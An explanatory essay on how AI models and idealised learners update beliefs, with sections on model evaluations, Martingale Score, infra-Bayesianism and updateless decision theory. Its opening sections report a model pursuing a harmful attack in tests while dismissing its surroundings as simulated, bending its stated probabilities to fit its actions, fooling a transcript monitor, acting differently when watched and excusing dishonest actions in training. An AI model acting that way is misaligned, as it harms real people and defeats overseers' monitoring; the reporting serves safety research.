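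In one exchange that Anthropic published, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1% to 2% or less. In 56% of cases where the model admitted some possibility of harm and the researchers challenged it, it fell back on saying that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. The model seems to have adjusted its stated probability to fit its action, whereas a Bayesian agent uses its probabilities to choose its action. Both organisations call this behaviour a form of biased or motivated reasoning.

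The model may hold one belief when answering a question and act on another, or on none. Across the models that continued in AISI's replay, only 11% to 57% of runs contained explicit reasoning about real harm. Asking a model about the issue makes it consider something it may not otherwise consider. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told its answers were private, compared with 13% otherwise, so its answers are an unreliable measure of its beliefs. Tools that translate the model's internal activity into text sometimes indicated a real environment when its reasoning described it as "simulated", but Anthropic regards this evidence as weak.

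Anthropic's and AISI's investigations seem to conflict. A plain statement stopped Mythos 5's original approach in Anthropic's test, but plain statements had no effect in AISI's. Where the statements appeared may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the most recent output, before the model had committed to its plan, while AISI put its clarifications in a long summary, after the model had spent many steps on the maintainer. Anthropic also tested a reminder of the task's limits, which stopped the model at once in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

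Mythos 5's failure to update is the third of the three ways to stay wrong. It clearly had access to the true hypothesis, since its copies recognised real outputs, and it received the evidence. But this classification assumes that an agent acts on its beliefs. If Mythos 5 didn't, correcting its belief would not have been enough. The "Epistemic Traps" experiments couldn't show whether the models acted on their beliefs, because they recorded only the models' choices.

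The stated belief also misled a monitor, another model that reads transcripts and flags dangerous behaviour. In Anthropic's test, the monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning behind them, and about 50% when it couldn't.

In AISI's wider test of 100 simulated scenarios, Claude models released after Mythos 5 attempted the full attack less often, but newer OpenAI models attempted it more often. The rate fell from 60% of runs for Mythos 5 to 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. It isn't clear how much of the fall among Claude models is real improvement, because the newer ones were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment and may have behaved better for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret,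 because in 89% of runs it correctly said that its tool results were fabricated.

### Measuring entrenchment

Controlled tests can compare a model's stated probabilities with a known standard, such as the *martingale property*, under which a Bayesian's expected future probability equals its current one. If a forecaster is at 70%, and the next piece of evidence will move it to either 90% or 40%, the move to 90% must have a probability of 60%, because 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%. Someone who knows only the current forecast should not be able to predict that it will rise or fall on average.

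*Martingale Score* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used this to test language models. The researchers recorded a model's probability for a claim before and after it reasoned about the question, and fitted a line that predicts the change from the starting value. The slope of that line is the score, and it should be zero. With a slope of 0.1, the gap between a claim that starts at 80% and one that starts at 20% widens by 6 percentage points on average. The slopes were positive across many models and set-ups in forecasting, questions about values, and reviews of academic papers, so reasoning tended to push the models further towards their first opinions. Where the right answers were known, higher scores went with lower accuracy.

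A positive slope can also occur when a model uses its evidence properly. If the model's first answers are too close to 50%, good reasoning will move them towards 0% or 100%. This is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, given the link with lower accuracy, but it could explain the slopes of particular models.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a first answer more directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview each chose between two answers to a factual question, then received advice from another model with a stated accuracy. When asking for a final answer, the researchers showed the first answer in some trials and hid it in others. The models were more confident in their first answer, and less willing to change it, when they could see it.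 Seeing it gave them no new evidence about the question, so this is another case of a model treating its own earlier output as support.

### Changing too readily

In the same experiment, the models also showed the opposite fault, giving too much weight to advice that contradicted them compared with advice that agreed. For a Bayesian, advice that is right 70% of the time changes the odds by a factor of 7/3 in either direction. A model that is 80% sure of its answer should become 90% sure if the adviser agrees and 63% sure if the adviser disagrees, so it should keep its answer either way.

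Opus 4.7's answers about permission may be an example of this fault. In 75% of cases it first said that it had authorisation, but when Anthropic's researchers asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that it did not. The internal research model at least partly admitted bias every time the researchers suggested it, and in 28% of answers it went on to conclude that its environment was real. Neither model had received new evidence. The concessions were correct, but a model that gives in to any sceptical question would make them too. To find out whether these models do that, the researchers would have to challenge true beliefs in the same way and count how often the models abandoned them. An April 2026 UK AISI study found that users' phrasing alone can change a model's tendency to agree with them.

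A model can therefore revise its own conclusions too rarely and also accept other people's too readily. Training it simply to revise its conclusions more often would make the second problem worse.

### Training models to update

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models how much to update their beliefs on new evidence. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user, then saw which flight the user preferred. Without fine-tuning, models improved little after the first round. The researchers then fine-tuned models to imitate a program that used Bayes' rule to infer the user's preferences. This worked better than training them on the user's actual choices, even though the program often guessed wrong in early rounds, when it had little evidence. Fine-tuning on the flight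 task also improved the models' recommendations for hotels and online shopping.

The flight task, with its five rounds of clear feedback, is much easier than taking hundreds of actions in an ambiguous environment. It also gives a model nothing to gain by misreading the evidence, whereas a model under pressure to finish an impossible task does have something to gain. Anthropic suspects that training contributed to the simulation belief, because many of its training environments are simulations and a model that assumes it is in one is usually right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions by saying that its surroundings were simulated. The rate fell during training, so Anthropic found no sign that training consistently rewarded this behavior.

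Anthropic omitted some environments that reward a model for accepting failure from Mythos 5's final training, and now considers that a mistake. It later resumed training from a checkpoint midway through that process, using a broader set of such environments. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from 5.2 at the checkpoint to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. The comparison used only 12 simulated scenarios and measured how the models reasoned about evidence, which had been a poor guide to what Mythos 5 would do.

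## Learners designed to admit that the truth may be missing from their hypotheses

Lower learning rates, switching between models and extra exploration help a learner make better use of the hypotheses it was given, but they do little if none of those hypotheses is good. Some researchers consider this situation normal and have designed learners to handle it.

### A world that contains the learner

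An agent that acts in the world is part of it, and it can't have a perfect model of itself. Vanessa Kosoy gave two reasons on the podcast AXRP (2021). If the agent could predict its own next action, it could read the prediction and do the opposite, much as Putnam's sequence is built to differ from a computable predictor's predictions. The agent also has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent does. A world that contains the agent takes at least as much computation as the agent, so none of the hypotheses can model it exactly.

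Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy point out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that even Solomonoff's predictor has this problem. Running it requires an oracle that can tell which programs eventually halt, and none of its hypotheses contains such an oracle.

Other agents cause the same difficulty. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it. For example, if the class contains every strategy that a computer can run in a second, a strategy that simulates all of them takes longer than a second. If Bob uses that strategy, Alice's model is misspecified. Finding a natural class that contains its own best learners is the *grain of truth problem*, which remains open according to *On the Computational Tractability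 of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026).

### Adding hypotheses along the way

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed *open-minded Bayesianism*, which lets a learner add hypotheses during an inquiry. The learner keeps a *catch-all*, which stands for every hypothesis that nobody has formulated yet. To admit a new hypothesis with probability p, it multiplies the probability of each old one by 1 − p. Suppose the learner gives 75% probability to the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and 25% to the hypothesis that it is fair. Adding a third hypothesis with 10% reduces these to 67.5% and 22.5%. Their ratio is still 3 to 1, so the learner keeps what it had learned about which is better.

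Deciding what p should be is harder. In one version, the catch-all reserves some prior weight for new hypotheses. Each new hypothesis takes a share, which Bayes' rule then adjusts according to how well the hypothesis fits the data already collected. If the true hypothesis is on the list and only finitely many others are ever added, the learner converges on the truth. But Sterkenburg and de Heide proved that adding new hypotheses endlessly can prevent this.

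The danger comes from hypotheses that overfit. Suppose a coin is fair, and after 1,000 flips someone proposes that those exact flips were bound to happen and that each later flip has a 90% chance of heads. This new hypothesis gives the recorded flips probability 1, while "fair" gives them 2^(−1,000). Even with a prior weight of one in a billion, the new hypothesis gets almost all the posterior probability, and the learner needs about 1,300 more flips to recover. By then someone may have proposed another hypothesis of the same kind. Each new hypothesis has to take a smaller share of the reserve, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because each extra flip that a hypothesis fits in hindsight offsets halving its share.

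Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is to treat a newcomer as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the learner did. It then gains nothing from hindsight, and the reserve limits how much probability all the newcomers together can take on arrival. If they take 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, a true hypothesis already on the list keeps at least

3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 58%

of the weight it would otherwise have had. The learner's forecasts therefore keep a grain of truth, and with true probability one, its forecasts of the next observation converge to the true ones. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that its forecasts of the entire future do too, but they have no proof.

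This protection also makes the learner slower to accept good hypotheses. Suppose a learner has considered only a fair coin for 10,000 flips, and someone then proposes the true hypothesis, "60% heads". The recorded flips favour the new hypothesis by about 200 nats, but the learner ignores those flips. If the new hypothesis starts with a probability of 1%, it needs about 230 more flips to reach even odds.

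The learner also depends on whoever supplies the hypotheses. The theorem applies only once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, and the method includes no rule for when to look for new hypotheses or how to invent them. Sterkenburg and de Heide suggest that a formal check of how well the model fits the data could be used to decide when to accept a new hypothesis, but they leave open how this would affect convergence.

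### Hypotheses about part of the world

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Appel introduced in 2020, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the truth. In its simplest form, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the true process only has to be in the set. The set is convex, which means that it contains every mixture of its members. For example, the hypothesis "every even bit is 0" is the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to a 0 at each even position, whatever they predict for the odd positions.

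An ordinary Bayesian learner with a poor hypothesis class may do badly on a sequence with an obvious pattern. The learner described earlier, which starts with all biases of a coin equally likely, follows Laplace's rule, so its forecasts stay close to the share of heads so far. In a published example, the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. By the end of each long run of heads, about two thirds of all flips have been heads, so the learner gives heads a probability of about ⅔ just as an even longer run of tails begins. Its forecast favours the wrong side for the first third of every run and swings between ⅓ and ⅔ forever. Guessing that each flip will match the last one would be wrong only about 20 times in the first million flips.

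Adding more hypotheses helps with this sequence, but each one must still assign a probability to every bit. Suppose a Bayesian considers two hypotheses. Under A, even bits are always 0 and odd bits are fair coin flips. Under B, every bit has a 90% chance of being 0. The even bits are actually always 0, and the odd bits follow no rule the learner could compute but happen to begin with a long stretch of zeros. A pair of zeros has a probability of 0.5 under A and 0.81 under B, so each pair multiplies the odds on B by 1.62. A is correct about the even bits, but the low probability it gives to zeros among the odd bits outweighs this. After 50 pairs, the odds on B have risen by a factor of about 30 billion, and the learner expects a tenth of the even bits to be 1s, although it has never seen one.

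The set-valued hypothesis "every even bit is 0" includes no such guess, and only a 1 at an even position contradicts it. Suppose the learner can bet that the next bit is 0, winning 1 unit if right and losing 20 if wrong. A Bayesian convinced of B expects to lose an average of 1.1 units per bet, so it declines every time. A learner that has accepted the set-valued hypothesis takes the bet at even positions and wins each time. It declines at odd positions because it would lose under the worst distribution in the set. So it earns 1 unit per pair of bits, whatever the odd bits are.

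AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked why a Bayesian couldn't just average all the distributions in the set. Kosoy replied that the average is itself a single distribution, so it makes concrete predictions about the bits that the hypothesis was meant to leave open. When Filan asked again in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy first raised a technical problem with averaging over a set in an infinite-dimensional space. In the earlier interview, Kosoy also described Bayesians as dogmatic, because all their hypotheses are simple enough to compute, so they give probability one to the world being simple enough to compute. A set can include worlds of any complexity, as long as they obey the rule that defines it.

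### Planning for the worst case

Each hypothesis of an infra-Bayesian agent is a set of probability distributions. The agent judges a policy under each hypothesis by the policy's lowest expected reward over the distributions in the set. If it has a prior over several sets, it averages these worst-case values, using the prior as weights, and chooses the policy with the highest average.

This caution helps against an opponent that the agent can't model. In one thought experiment, Omega, a very reliable predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega asks only one, and the agent may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if it's right and losing $1 if it's wrong. A Bayesian that doesn't realise that Omega's choice depends on its bets thinks this is a good deal. But Omega asks a question the Bayesian will get wrong whenever there is one, and the Bayesian would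 get both right only a quarter of the time, so it loses 47.5 cents a round on average. If it notices that "yes" keeps losing and switches to "no", Omega adapts. An infra-Bayesian that assumes nothing about how Omega chooses questions sees that any bet might have a negative expected value, so it declines and loses nothing.

Updating is harder than with ordinary probabilities. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, the agent sees a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns ½ after tails whatever it says, and after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the flip, the best plan is to always say "tails", which guarantees an average of at least ½, whereas saying what the coin shows guarantees only ¼.

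Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent now considers only what can still happen, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent has no reason to keep to its plan. The update rule avoids this by also recording the agent's expected reward from the branch that didn't happen, which is ½ in the first environment and ¼ in the second. Saying "heads" then has a worst-case value of ¼ and saying "tails" ½, as before the flip. In the full theory, each member of a set is therefore a scaled probability distribution and a constant for rewards on branches that observation has ruled out.

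Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) show the drawback of this caution in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, which tested the first working infra-Bayesian agent on bandit problems. One arm paid 1 unit on 70% of pulls and the other on 30%. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also occasionally lost the agent 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent left the probability of being in a risky world unspecified, while the Bayesian agents started with a fixed one.

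| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In the mostly safe worlds, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 units of regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 means about 99 such pulls. The agent avoided the better arm because it might be a trap, so it never learned that the arm was safe. AIXI with a dogmatic prior makes the same mistake, although the infra-Bayesian agent's avoidance comes from its decision rule and not from a large prior weight on disaster.

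In another test, Aryal and colleagues told the agent only that the first arm would pay on 30% to 70% of pulls and the second on 40% to 80%, and that the rates could change at any time. The agent always chose the second arm, and would have done so however often the first arm paid more. That is sensible if an opponent controls the rates, but wasteful otherwise. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed rates would also choose the second arm, so this test shows an advantage only over Bayesians with more extreme priors.

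### How quickly such a learner can learn

The formal guarantees concern a special kind of regret. In Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, each arm has a set of distributions, and nature may pick any member of the set in each round, even one chosen to hurt the agent. The agent doesn't know which sets belong to which arms. If V is the highest average reward that any arm guarantees against the worst choices in its set, then over N rounds

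regret = N × V − the agent's expected total reward

One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but they switch between the beach and the cinema unpredictably, perhaps in response to the lights. The city can learn the average total but not how the trips will divide between the two. Kosoy proved that regret over N rounds of problems like this grows roughly as √N, so the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero. Standard bandit methods don't cover this case, because driver behaviour follows no fixed distribution and a small change in the lights may have a large effect.

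Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the theory to a much wider range of problems, including reinforcement learning in which an agent moves between a limited number of states. Regret there is of order √T after T episodes, compared with T^(2/3) in earlier work. They also showed that if several of the agent's hypotheses are true, its average reward eventually roughly matches or exceeds the best value that any of them guarantees. In the example with the bits, a learner that also considers "every bit is 0" will win at the odd positions too if that hypothesis is true.

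This is still a modest standard, because an agent can have no regret but earn far less than it could have. Appel and Kosoy chose it because regret can grow exponentially with episode length under the usual alternative, which compares the agent with the best actions in hindsight.

Some classes of set-valued hypotheses are too broad to learn. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner that may predict several labels for each item. The learner makes a mistake if it leaves out the actual label or includes one that the true hypothesis rules out. Over N rounds, the lowest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee is either constant, about √N, or about N, depending on the class. In the last case, the learner may keep making mistakes at a steady rate.

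The other obstacle is computation, since Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found the first special case that has an efficient algorithm. In their setting, the arms and outcomes each form a ball, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that link an arm to its average outcome.

A simpler version of their algorithm plays the same arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps a region of arm and outcome pairs that it considers possible, and expands the region when a block's average falls outside it. If the region contains no possible outcome for some arm, the learner tries that arm next. Otherwise it picks the arm with the best worst case within the region. The region starts small, so these worst-case estimates are optimistic, and the learner discovers that an estimate is too high by playing that arm. A block's average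 is off by about 1/√n, and the learner expands the region only about log n times, so its regret over T rounds is of order n + T/√n. Setting n to T^(2/3) makes both terms T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a regret of 10,000 over a million rounds, which the full algorithm reduces to about √T, or 1,000.

Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so efficient algorithms for them almost certainly don't exist. An agent that doesn't model the whole world can therefore still need an infeasible amount of computation.

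### An agent that never abandons its prior

The infra-Bayesian update makes an agent consider what would have happened if a coin had landed the other way. *Updateless decision theory* bases every choice on this kind of reasoning. The agent picks the policy that does best on average under its prior, then follows it without ever updating the prior. Observations determine only which part of the policy applies.

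The standard argument for this uses another game with Omega, in which Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. An agent with a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average. An agent that updates on seeing tails refuses to pay, so it never receives the $10,000.

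The researcher Abram Demski has argued that such an agent may be unable to learn. If Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin flip, the calculation under the prior never changes, so the agent pays forever for the sake of a world it knows isn't real. In another of Demski's examples, the agent's prior gives a 50% chance to living in a world of lizards who reward agents for updating in the ordinary way. The agent can see that it lives on Earth, but it still does what the lizards want if their reward is large enough. An ordinary Bayesian could dismiss the lizards after looking around, but this agent never updates its prior.

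Demski defends *open-minded updatelessness*, in which the agent can revise its prior when it thinks of new possibilities or changes its mind about which prior is reasonable. A simple agent of this kind would act on the beliefs it held 100 weeks ago. It would pay Omega after a new coin flip, because those beliefs don't include the result, but not for a flip it saw more than 100 weeks ago.

One reader objected that a good prior would make this unnecessary, because it would give lizards and vengeful gods very little probability from the start. Another pointed out that worlds that punish an action might balance those that reward it. Demski conceded overstating how often the problem would arise, but doubted that everything would cancel out. Demski's main reply is that people don't know exactly which prior they endorse. If an agent is undecided between two priors, one of which would lead to disaster,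 it should find out which is right and drop the other.

An updateless agent can sometimes do this without changing its prior. Suppose it thinks rainbows and puppies are equally likely to be what is worth making, and it will see evidence that settles the question. Making rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are right, and making puppies is worth 90 if puppies are right. Following the evidence is then worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 50. But suppose each theory of value also gives equal weight to what the agent would do in the world where the other theory is right. Always making rainbows is then worth ½ × 200 = 100, while following the evidence is still worth 95, so the agent makes rainbows even after it learns that puppies are right.

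The objection about good priors is correct if someone can supply a good prior. Otherwise an open-minded agent has to decide which revisions to trust, and Demski offers no theorem for doing so. Each revision also gives up some of the benefit of commitment, since an agent that will eventually stop paying Omega can expect less from Omega. Another critic argued that no general rule can separate safe revisions from unsafe ones, because every revision an agent might make is punished in some possible world. Demski was willing to assume that such worlds don't occur to get a clean theory, provided the resulting agent would still behave fairly sensibly in them.
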